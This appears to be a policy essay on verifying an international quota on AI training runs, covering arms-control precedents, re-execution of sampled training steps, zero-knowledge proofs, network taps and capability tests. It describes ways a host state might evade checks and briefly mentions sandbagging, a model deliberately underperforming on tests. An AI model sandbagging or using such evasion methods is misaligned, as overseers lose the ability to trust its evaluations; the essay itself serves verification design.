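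According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but not that the trade-off caused 40% of all arming. Their claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off is impossible to test. Still, a run quota could face a problem like the one in Iraq. A host state might refuse to open an hour of its records because that hour contains military intelligence work, and the inspecting state would have trouble telling whether the host was hiding a violation.

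Checking 3,800 hours instead of 380 would make the problem worse. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, argues that even brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how fast a state could mobilise its computing power. The inspecting state could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. The contributor proposes designing monitoring so that the host state can verify for itself what the instruments collected and passed on, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

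Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees everything but reports only whether a state is complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but each state has to trust the third party not to leak or take sides. The CIA penetrated inspection teams in Iraq even though they worked for a United Nations commission.

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 kinds of military technology by distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when distinguishability is low, and that access reveals more unrelated secrets when integration is high.

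Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same enrichment plant can serve either purpose. But nuclear technology is separate from most other military and industrial activity, so many states have accepted intrusive inspections of it. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used. They place five in this zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. The only arms-control agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

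The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show how this happens. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft could reveal too much about American military capabilities.

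Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and states will be reluctant to show each other code they use everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but violations would then be discovered only after the damage. A run quota needs to prevent the run itself, so it can't rely on that alternative.

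Their forecast may be too pessimistic for part of a quota. It concerns limits on military uses of AI, whereas a quota starts with the size and number of runs. A large run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity whether its purpose is military or civilian, so an inspecting state can learn something about its size without determining its purpose. The War on the Rocks article likewise places large computing sites between missile silos, which are easy to see and recognise, and biotechnology, which is neither. A rule about permitted purposes moves the quota back towards the dead zone, because inspectors then have to look at code and data. The classification is also only a rough guide, because Vaynman and Volpe assigned the categories themselves and politics contributed to most of the failures they describe.

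### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always use station data to tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The two sides disagreed mainly about how many visits to allow each year.

Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet government withdrew its offer, saying the West only wanted to send in spies. An American negotiator recalled in the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had asked him in October 1962 whether two or three would be acceptable. By February 1963 the United States had lowered its demand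 to seven, and the Soviet side was again willing to consider two or three.

The sampling formula suggests that neither three nor seven visits a year could have guaranteed much. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them were secret tests. If inspectors chose at random, three visits would give a 14% chance of finding a test, and seven would give 30%. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but nobody could have derived seven visits from a requirement for 95% detection.

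The War on the Rocks article concludes that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and there is good support for this. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes disagreement even within the Kennedy administration about how many inspections it needed. *Towards a Test Ban*, a March 1963 comment in the student newspaper *The Harvard Crimson*, noted that by asking for only seven inspections, the United States had tacitly admitted that a few would do. The Soviet offer of three similarly implied that a few foreign inspectors were no great danger.

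The two governments never compromised on the number of inspections. On 15 July 1963, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Nikita Khrushchev told the American and British envoys in Moscow that he would allow no inspections at all. The envoys replied that they could accept an uninspected ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect tests from outside. The treaty signed that summer left underground testing legal, and both countries continued it for decades.

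Negotiators for a run quota could get stuck in the same way, with one side asking for 380 checked hours and the other offering 100. Checking 380 hours would have a 95% chance of detecting a 69-hour run, while checking 100 would have a 55% chance. The table of losses and gains might help them decide whether that difference is worth losing the agreement over. If both sides believed that the loss from getting caught would be twice the possible gain from cheating, 100 hours would be enough.

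### Why a leading state might refuse

All these calculations assume that both states want an agreement. The state with the better AI may not want one if it expects to stay ahead, because inspections would reveal its methods to its rival and give the rival time to respond. The War on the Rocks article argues that monitoring suits rivals who both want to avoid surprises, but accepts that a state expecting a decisive and lasting advantage has little reason to take part.

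In the newsletter essay *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a broader objection to the AI Futures Project's Plan A. He argues that a shared fear of dangerous AI does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits or who benefits from a slowdown. Washington would find it hard to accept a deal that helped Chinese firms catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. In his view, better verification can't help if one side finds the terms unacceptable. He notes that individual Plan A authors give the plan a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis gives it about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

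One reply is that a lead may not last. A leading state that can't be sure of staying ahead also gains from knowing what its rival is doing, because a surprise could force it into an expensive emergency effort. Limited monitoring is most plausible in this situation, according to the War on the Rocks article. The reply is weaker for a quota than for an agreement that only requires states to report their runs, because a quota also makes the leader give up runs it would like to make.

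In Coe and Vaynman's model, arming is costly, so two states that stop doing it have savings to share, and the one that gives up more can be compensated elsewhere. But a large training run, unlike a warship, may produce a model that brings in billions of dollars, so giving up runs could cost more than it saves. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar problem from the interwar years, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to verify than a ban on military ones but would have badly damaged the civilian economy.

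The limits also need not be equal. In 1922 Britain and the United States accepted a cap on battleships that allowed Japan only about three-fifths as much tonnage as each of them. That ratio made the treaty attractive to the two leading powers, and it held for more than a decade. But Japan resented the ratio and left the system in the 1930s. A quota of six runs for the leading state and four for its rival might likewise be easier for the leading state to accept, but the rival might come to resent it and withdraw.

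Friedman still favours some cooperation, starting with smaller steps such as advance notice of certain activities, managed access to declared civilian sites and some relief from American controls on chip exports in return for compliance. Export relief would give China a reason to accept inspections. The United States could also withdraw it if the checks found a hidden run, and this larger penalty would reduce the number of checks needed to deter one.

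## Experiments on checking the computation of a declared run

The sampling arithmetic in the previous section depends on an inspector being able to check whether the host state truthfully described any chosen hour of recorded computing. The main method is re-execution, which means repeating a sampled part of the computation and comparing the result with the recorded one. Researchers have tried it on models with up to a few billion weights, far smaller than those a quota would restrict.

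### One check from start to finish

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft by a MIRI researcher, gives the most detailed account of how a whole check might work. It is written for rival states that expect each other to cheat and steal secrets. The draft mainly describes how to check requests to a finished model, but a similar sequence of steps would suit a restricted run.

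Before the run starts, the host state makes cryptographic commitments to its training code, data and starting weights, and it commits to checkpoints as the run proceeds. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, keeps these commitments compact. It divides a run into segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each one, along with a list of the data used. It then combines the commitments for many segments into one short commitment and publishes it. Anyone who later receives a segment can check it against the published commitment without seeing the other segments.

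Devices supplied by the inspecting state make a separate record. In Cankaya's design, these are network taps, which copy the traffic on the cables into and out of a group of servers. Each tap converts the traffic into codes, called commitments, and sends only these to the inspecting state. The host state keeps the traffic and recalculates the codes to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else. The host state also lists what each stretch of traffic contained.

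The inspecting state then picks segments at random. *SciCheck* uses random numbers generated only after the commitments are public, so the trainer cannot prepare particular segments for inspection. After each draw, the trainer can delete the segments that were not picked.

The host state brings the chosen data into a secure evaluation room, a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre. The draft calls for at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the host state, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. Each repeats the computation, and an answer leaves the room only if the results match. If the check finds no problems, the answer may contain only the codes of the checked data. Nuclear inspectors have used a similar arrangement, in which a machine measures the radiation from a warhead behind a barrier and shows them only whether the warhead passed.

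The host state fails the check if it cannot produce data that match a commitment. A different result from a repeated computation is more ambiguous, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya leaves the rules for investigating such cases to negotiators.

### From matching segments to the size of a run

Suppose a full-size run trains the 500-billion-weight model from the first section on 33 trillion tokens, adjusting the weights after every 33 million tokens. Each adjustment is one training step, and it takes

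6 × (5 × 10^11 weights) × (3.3 × 10^7 tokens) ≈ 10^20 FLOP

The run has a million steps, which gives 10^26 FLOP. On the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each step lasts about 2.5 seconds.

Re-executing a step checks the declared FLOP per step, because the repeated step would produce different weights if the host state had declared a smaller model or fewer tokens than it used. The commitments give the number of steps, because the end weights of each segment have to match the starting weights of the next. Multiplying the two figures gives the total FLOP of the run.

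Random checks are much worse at detecting omitted steps. Suppose the host state saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, which makes 10,000 segments, and hides 200,000 extra steps between two neighbouring checkpoints. Only one segment is false, and checking 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Inspectors would also need to look for segments in which the weights moved unusually far. They could check the site's yearly account too, since 200,000 steps would occupy all the chips for almost six days.

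The host state could also start from a model it had secretly trained earlier. To prevent this, both states could contribute, on the day the run begins, to the random numbers that set the starting weights. If the run openly continues from an earlier model, its first commitment should match that model's last one. The standing commission could then add the FLOP of both runs, if the agreement counts them together.

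These checks need a lot of computing and storage. The whole site takes 250 seconds to run a 100-step segment, so a secure cluster with 1,000 chips would need about seven hours to repeat it. Repeating 380 segments, the number of checks used in the previous section, would take about 110 days. A full training checkpoint takes up 6 terabytes, at roughly 12 bytes per weight. The site would save about 2 petabytes of checkpoints a day, so it would help to draw the samples daily and delete the checkpoints that aren't needed for them.

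Confirming the declared runs does not verify the other work on the same chips, which the host state would list in its yearly account. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest re-executing samples of that work too, as part of what they call compute accounting.

Undeclared speed matters here as it does for a single run. If the site ran at 50% of theoretical speed instead of the declared 40%, it would gain about 3 × 10^26 FLOP over a year, enough for three full-size runs. Baker and colleagues' list of research problems includes estimating the highest speed a given workload could reach and how much power it should draw.

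### Why two honest computers can disagree

A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after most additions, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

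AI chips split long sums into many parts and add them in parallel. The order of addition can slightly change the result, and it depends on the type of chip, the software and how many inputs the chip processes together. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this effect in models that turn text into lists of numbers. Changing the number of texts processed together changed values by about 10^-7 with 32-bit numbers, and by about 10^-4 with 16-bit numbers on a graphics chip. One method using 8-bit numbers produced changes of up to 0.03. Repeating a calculation under the same conditions gave identical results.

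During training, each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small differences carry over and may grow. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a difference to accept. *SciCheck* measures the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

relative error = distance between repeated and declared end weights ÷ distance between start weights and declared end weights

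If the weights moved 10 units and the two end points are 0.01 apart, the relative error is 0.1%. A very strict tolerance would produce false accusations, and a loose one would let the host state change the training without failing a check.

### Training experiments

Jia and colleagues proposed the basic method, proof-of-learning, in 2021. The trainer records its checkpoints and the order of its data, and a verifier repeats selected updates. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to agreements between states. In his design, which he did not build, chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights they hold, and inspectors compare the logs from a sample of chips with the developer's training record.

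Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried a method the same year that needed less computation, called proof-of-training-data. Because a model tends to fit recently seen examples unusually well, the method can give evidence of what the model trained on and when. Later tests in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) exposed a serious gap, as the method could not reliably detect extra, undeclared data. Other researchers worked on making training exactly reproducible by controlling the order of calculations or logging how numbers were rounded, but this added work for the trainer.

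In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) allow results to differ and measure how much honest results vary. They repeated the same training on ten types of graphics chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. At each comparison, they looked at the gradients, the numbers the software uses to change each weight. They set a limit for each of several percentiles, based on the differences they saw in honest runs. A set of percentiles is more likely than a single average to reveal a large change to a few weights.

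The experiments covered four models for language and images, including the four-billion-weight language model Qwen3-4B. Su and colleagues set the limits from the first 100 steps and tested them on the next 3,000 honest steps, of which at most 0.433% were wrongly rejected. They then widened the limits threefold and reused them with other data, chip types and settings, where the average error was 0.055% and the worst was 1.1%.

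Over a year of inspections with 380 independent checks, a false-alarm rate of 0.055% would give an honest host state a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. At 0.433% the chance would be 81%, and at 1.1% it would be over 98%. The parties would need a second test for every alarm, or limits set for the exact chips and software in use.

The widened limits also caught every example of four kinds of dishonest training, such as skipping a tenth of the data or secretly using less precise numbers. These typically produced differences hundreds to millions of times larger than the limits allowed. In a harder test, a trainer who knew the limits tried to change selected answers without exceeding them. Without a check, the trainer changed 86% of the selected answers from Qwen3-4B. Proof-of-training-data did not reduce that figure, but Su and colleagues' limits reduced it to zero.

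They also claim an advantage over proof-of-learning, but the evidence is less clear. Although they say in the introduction that attacks succeeded against proof-of-learning even when the verifier could check single steps, no attack succeeded in that setting in their results. Proof-of-learning did allow changes about a hundred times larger than their own limits did.

Verification added 14.3% to the computation when the trainer saved evidence only every 2,000 steps, not counting the one-time work of setting the limits. The system was built for companies that hire contractors to adapt existing models, and it does not keep the data private during a dispute. It also relies on an honest party to set the limits. Two rival states could set them together when they jointly measure an ordinary run in each country.

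Liu and Sharma check the weights more often but repeat less of the training. Their software takes a small fingerprint of the weights at every update and repeats about 1% of the updates on the training machine itself. A trainer who secretly changed the weights between updates would have to alter so many weights that the fingerprints would almost certainly reveal the change. This could help detect steps hidden between checkpoints.

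The tests used models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the larger models, trained on two graphics chips, the system slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory. The measurements covered 100 million tokens, so the largest test used about 10^18 FLOP, roughly 80 million times less than a full-size restricted run. The fast version also depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and it assumes the trainer cannot forge what that program does. That assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, but an inspecting state could hardly rely on it against a rival's intelligence service.

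### Exact repetition

Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) questions whether inspectors need to accept any difference in results, at least for inference. The paper reports results identical to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format, batch size and way of splitting the model across chips stayed the same. Results also matched across chips of the same type rented from different companies. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add partial results in the order they arrive, which can vary between runs.

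Cankaya then wrote a program that imitates four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. It reproduced the exact values inside Qwen 3 4B, a language model with 36 layers. The host state would have to record the software and hardware it used and how many requests it processed together. With that information, inspectors could treat any mismatch as a clear failure instead of arguing over how large a difference to allow. The program is a proof of concept, and nobody has optimised it for speed.

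A reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition of training would require every piece of software in a data centre to behave predictably, and that one update could spoil it. Cankaya replied that predictable results are already normal for inference, but suggested starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. The lack of training checks would be a serious gap in a quota, which mainly restricts training. For now, it seems more practical to check restricted runs using a tolerance like the one Su and colleagues use, and to check the rest of the site's work by exact repetition.

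| Work | What was tested | Errors | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Training of four models, up to four billion weights, on ten chip types | At most 0.433% of honest steps rejected; 1.1% when reusing limits on other data | 14.3% more computing |
| Liu and Sharma | Training of models with up to two billion weights | Near-certain detection of data changes large enough to matter | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
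| Cankaya | Inference on a four-billion-weight model, four chip types imitated | Exact match under recorded conditions | Little for the operator; imitation is slow |

### Telling training from inference

The host state will say that, outside its restricted runs, its site mostly answers customers' questions. The inspecting state needs to confirm that this work is inference and not training. One option is to make training physically difficult whenever no restricted run is under way.

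Chips that train a model together have to share their gradients. For the 500-billion-weight model, one set of gradients takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per weight. A group of 128 H100s running the same model could produce at most about 50,000 tokens a second, which is only a few hundred kilobytes of text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest fast connections within small groups of chips and very slow connections between groups, so that the slow links would carry text but not gradients.

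A group of 128 H100s working alone for a year performs about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the smallest restricted run. If the groups cannot train together, the site cannot carry out a restricted run. The host state could reconnect them for its four declared runs and separate them afterwards, with inspectors watching. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment and no access to code, but they warn that new methods for training across distant data centres need less communication, so the speed limit would need regular review.

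Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well, so much of the computing is ordinary inference, and the chips share changes to the weights less often. An inspector would have to look for the weight updates themselves, because evidence that a model was producing text does not show that its weights stayed fixed.

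Inspectors could also infer the kind of work from electricity use, temperature or memory activity. Cankaya's draft describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI system used such readings to distinguish training from inference and estimate the size of the model. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a state that deliberately disguises its work. The method might work better if inspectors could first see the code briefly and collect correctly labelled readings.

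Re-running the computations behind sampled answers gives stronger evidence. If the declared model reproduces the recorded answers, the inspecting state knows that those computations took place as declared. Where exact repetition would take too much computation, statistical methods can test whether an answer probably came from the declared model. These methods leave some small differences unexplained, which a dishonest operator might use to carry hidden information. Even a perfect match does not rule out other work on the same chips at the same time, so this method also depends on accounting for speed and chip-hours.

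### Zero-knowledge proofs

Re-execution requires the host state to put its model and data into a room with its rival's computers. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. It is a mathematical certificate that a computation followed stated rules, and anyone can check it without seeing the private data used.

*zkDL* (2023) presents its method as the first zero-knowledge proof for training neural networks. According to Liu and Sharma, the method took just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million weights. Researchers have since produced proofs for much larger models, but the largest of these cover inference or fine-tuning rather than training a new model.

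*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects figures on how long proofs of AI computations take. Proving that a 13-billion-weight model processed 2,048 tokens correctly took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of fine-tuning that changes only a small added part of the model took 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Checking a finished proof usually takes seconds or less.

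Proofs are slow partly because they use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, often about 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. Proofs also have to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-weight model, this required 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the software had to handle one layer at a time to fit the work on an 80-gigabyte chip.

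If the factor of a thousand also applied to full training, proving 0.1% of a restricted run would take as much computing as the run itself. Proving one step from each of 380 samples would occupy the whole 100,000-chip site for about 11 days. The proofs could take even more computing than this, since nobody in Xia and colleagues' survey had proved a training step that changed all of a large language model's weights.

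Proofs of inference are closer to practical use. Cankaya calculates in a draft that 100 chips, out of a fleet of 200,000, could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a 13-billion-weight model. If every proof succeeded, the inspecting state could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. For a model a hundred times larger, Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation. Xia and colleagues also list a much faster result, 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-weight model on one H100, but it comes from a company's blog post that no independent experts have reviewed.

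Another kind of proof, which takes less computation, shows that a finished model reaches a claimed score on examples chosen by an auditor. The amount of computation does not depend on how long the training took, and one test on a 13-billion-weight model took 131 seconds. But checking a quota requires knowing how much computing produced the model, which cannot be determined from a score. It may be more useful to build the limits into the proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that fail if the trainer breaks its declared rules or quotas, and that keep the training examples and gradients hidden.

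The proofs still reveal some information about the run. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure has to be public, because the verifier needs to know which computation the proof describes. Leading companies treat their training methods as trade secrets, and their governments may regard them as military secrets. Most proof systems also reveal the structure of the model. Researchers have hidden this structure for small image-recognition models, revealing only their approximate scale.

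Rounding causes another problem. The proofs generally cover a whole-number version of the model, whose results differ slightly from the chips' results. An exact match would require the proof to reproduce the chips' rounding, and researchers do not yet know how much computation that would add.

### Features in the chip or devices beside it

Both re-execution and proofs need a trustworthy record of what the chips did. Baker and colleagues compare three technical ways to get one, alongside intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews. They think a full version of any of these could verify compliance by itself, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers solve several remaining problems.

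Some AI chips already have security features such as secure boot, which lets a chip start only approved software, and Confidential Computing, which protects data while the chip works on it and can produce a signed statement about the software the chip is running. In principle, these features could keep the most detailed record of the computation because they are closest to it. But the inspecting state would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. China would have to rely on features designed by Nvidia, and the United States would have to rely on those in Chinese chips.

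That trust is hard to establish by inspection. Cankaya's draft cites research showing that a manufacturer can alter a chip in ways that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal. It also notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both rival states could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Replacing insecure AI chips would also take years.

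Separate devices can work with the chips a data centre already has. In Cankaya's design, each state trusts only its own electronics. The parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as a glass splitter that sends the same light to two places, or a link that carries light one way. Inspectors can examine these under a microscope or take them away for testing. The draft aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

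Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use network taps, but an agreement between rivals would need versions that withstand attack by a foreign government. Nobody has yet built the fixed-circuit filter that Cankaya wants for removing hidden signals from network traffic. Training is harder to tap than inference because either the monitored area would have to include every chip in the run, or the taps would have to handle the very fast links between chips. The engineering company Amodo Design is studying whether simple optical splitters work at those speeds.

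Power meters and similar sensors reveal less, and inspectors can install them without touching the network. They could show whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used. Baker and colleagues would combine them with re-execution in a secure cluster, because power readings alone are weak evidence of which model the chips were training.

Scher and Thiergart describe a different device that could do more: a sealed processor, placed between a chip and its network, that takes snapshots of the chip's memory or controls which other chips it can contact. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips, but they did not report a working device.

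| Method | Who has to trust whom | What it could expose | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution in a secure room | Each state trusts its own computers; both inspect the optical links | Weights, code and data, if the room leaks | Re-execution tested on small models; room only designed |
| Features built into chips | Inspecting state trusts the chip's designer and manufacturer | Whatever the chip records, if somebody breaks its security | Basic features in use; protection against states unsolved |
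| Network taps | Each state checks the tap's output with its own electronics | Amount of traffic, and its content if the tap leaks | Ordinary taps in use; treaty version designed |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspecting state trusts its own sensors | How heavily the site is working | Meters exist; methods of analysis unfinished |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Both states trust the mathematics and the software | Training method and usually the model's structure | Laboratory tests on inference and fine-tuning |

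The secure room is the greatest risk to the host state, because its rival's computers handle the weights there. Even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged computer could leak one bit by producing a wrong answer and stopping the release of a result. Cankaya's draft therefore proposes that the parties agree on a limit for such faults and investigate once it is reached. The room could hold as few as three racks of servers, which guards can watch far more closely than a whole data centre.

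The draft also includes an optional way to show that a group of servers holds no hidden model. The inspecting state fills all their memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A server that still held other data would not have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing part from another machine would take measurably longer. Filling the working memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. Amodo Design has begun early experiments, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that the timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a network. After a safety study, the method could confirm that a restricted model was gone from those machines, but it could not rule out copies elsewhere.

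## Tests of whether a run served its permitted purpose

Re-execution can show how large a run was and whether the host state described the computation correctly, but not what the run was for. Researchers studying defences against hacking may need to train a model that hacks well, and they still have that model afterwards. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably reduce some risks and also make it a better product. The same chips and code, and most of the same data, could serve either aim, and the engineers may well have both in mind.

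The inspecting state can leave intent aside and ask four questions that evidence can answer:

- Did the run follow a plan that the host state had filed in advance?
- Was the training data of the declared kind?
- What can the resulting model do?
- Where did its weights go?

Good answers would make it much harder to use a safety run for other purposes, though they would not prove that the host state meant well. Judges have already settled one dispute in this way, over a research exemption for whaling.

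### Japan's research whaling

The whaling convention of 1946 lets a government issue special permits to kill whales for scientific research and set the number itself. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic in 1987 and started a larger programme, JARPA II, in 2005. Under JARPA II, Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales a year, and sales of the meat helped to pay for the research. In 2010 Australia took Japan to court, arguing that JARPA II was not whaling for scientific research.

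In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether Japan's whaling programme involved scientific research and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. The court did not define science or rate the importance of the objectives. Officials' private motives did not decide the matter, and a government could have other reasons for whaling as long as the research objectives alone justified the number of whales killed. Japan could sell the meat, but it could not raise money by killing more whales than the research needed.

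The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014* (2014) lists seven kinds of evidence that the judges considered. Each has a fairly close equivalent for an AI run.

| Evidence | What the judges found | Question for an AI run |
|---|---|---|
| Need to kill whales | Reasonable for some data, but Japan had not studied how far other methods could replace it | Could a run below the threshold answer the question? |
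| Scale | About twice as many minke whales as the earlier programme, for largely the same objectives | Why does the study need this much computation? |
| Choice of sample size | Little explanation | Do smaller trials support the planned size? |
| Target and actual catch | 850 minke whales planned each year; 103 caught in 2012–13 | Did the run match its plan? |
| Timetable | No end date | When does the study end? |
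| Scientific output | Two peer-reviewed papers, after about 3,600 minke whales | What did the researchers report? |
| Cooperation | Little with other research projects | Did other safety researchers take part? |

Twelve of the sixteen judges concluded that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, although the activities could broadly count as research. They ordered Japan to revoke the permits and grant no more for that programme.

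Japan's failure to catch as many whales as it had planned counted against it in court. Its officials said that a smaller catch could still give useful results, yet they never lowered the target or changed the objectives. The judges inferred that the target had been larger than the research needed. They also noted that the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the programme was "necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". An AI inspector could reason similarly if a host state planned a run of 10^26 FLOP, stopped at 3 × 10^25 and reported that it had learned everything it wanted. The state should have to explain why it asked for the larger run.

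The judges found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met the Commission's rules on submitting research proposals for review. Submitting a complete plan on time therefore does not prove that the activity serves its permitted purpose.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, by one of the four dissenters, argued that the Commission's Scientific Committee, not the court, should review the design of a research programme. It also argued that it was inconsistent to call the activities scientific research and then deny that the permits were for that purpose. The first objection has some force, and a quota agreement could meet it by giving the review to technical staff. The second seems weaker, because a run can include real safety research and still be ten times larger than that research needs.

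The Commission repeated the judges' criteria later that year in *Resolution 2014-5* (2014), including the requirement that the state issuing a permit explain the objective basis for its decision. This rule would suit a quota well because the host state knows why it chose a certain size, while the inspecting state can only guess.

Japan then wrote a new programme to fit the judgment. The Fisheries Agency of Japan published the main criticisms with its answer to each. One answer was a new study of whether DNA from small skin samples could reveal a whale's age. The new target was 333 minke whales a year. A host state could likewise learn to write plans that pass review. Even so, the review more than halved the planned catch of a government that wanted to continue whaling.

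The case also took nearly four years, while the whaling continued. The court could decide it only because Australia and Japan had both accepted its jurisdiction in advance, and neither the United States nor China accepts it that way today. Two rivals would have to apply the criteria themselves, in a standing commission where either can block a finding.

### Comparing the run with its plan

A plan for a restricted run would need to state the research question and explain why a smaller run could not answer it. It would also give the code, the data, the planned FLOP, the tests, the results that would make researchers stop early, and the date for deleting the model. The host state could hand over a readable summary and a cryptographic commitment to the rest. Inspectors in the secure room would then compare sampled segments of the run with the committed code and data.

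The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar advance-notice system. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing would check for the notice before giving them access. The Board considers this technically feasible. At a site that the host state controls, though, no independent company controls the developer's access to the chips. If the site normally keeps its chips in separate groups to prevent large training runs, inspectors could insist on seeing the commitment to a plan before anyone reconnects the groups.

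Inspectors have compared research with a filed plan before, most closely in Iran's centrifuge programme. Researchers have tested commitments and re-execution on small AI models. No two states have combined these methods to check an AI run.

The main practical difficulty is that engineers change their plans during a run. They may find faulty data in the second week, or adjust the training settings because the model has stopped improving. The agreement could require them to log each change, with a reason, within a day. A few changes would be normal, but a run that ended with different data, tests and research question would no longer be the run the host state declared.

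### Checking the kind of data

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that outsiders can verify the origin of training data now or will be able to in the near future. Re-executing a segment of training can tie it to a particular set of data. Inspectors then have to find out what the data contain, which is difficult because a training set of 33 trillion tokens is too large for people to read.

They can sample instead. If 0.1% of the documents are of a forbidden kind, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the share is 0.001%, the same chance requires a sample of 300,000. Software could sort that many inside the secure room and release only the totals. Neither state would trust the other's sorting software, so they would probably run both programs and examine the documents that the two programs classified differently.

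Even perfectly sorted data are weak evidence of a run's purpose. General text and code make up most of the data for almost any large model, whatever its purpose. Specialised safety data are also ambiguous, because a set of dangerous requests used to teach a model to refuse could teach it to comply if paired with different answers.

For reinforcement learning, the declared data would have to include the tasks and the program that scores the model's answers. These reveal more about a run's purpose than general text does. For example, a scoring program that rewards a model for breaking into test networks trains the model to hack, even if the plan describes the run differently, and inspectors would want to know why a safety study needed that training.

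### Testing what the model can do

Inspectors could test a model before and after a run to see which abilities the run added. For a run that continues from an existing model, they would test the starting weights, a few checkpoints and the final weights. A new model starts from random weights and has no abilities, so they would instead compare the trained model with a forecast in the plan, based on smaller models trained the same way.

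Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: testing the right model, keeping the test secure for both sides, and making the test effective. Cryptographic commitments can help with the first by showing that the tested weights are the ones the run produced. For the second, the Confidential Computing feature in some recent chips lets the host state supply a secret model and the inspecting state supply secret questions, and reveals only the results. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the current version of this feature would withstand a determined government, as does the UN Scientific Advisory Board. The secure room would be safer, but nobody has built one.

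The third and most serious difficulty is that capability tests are much better at finding abilities than at ruling them out. A model that solves a hacking problem clearly has that ability, but a model that has it may still fail because the question was badly worded, it lacked suitable tools or it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies test capabilities routinely, so this is the most practised of the purpose checks.

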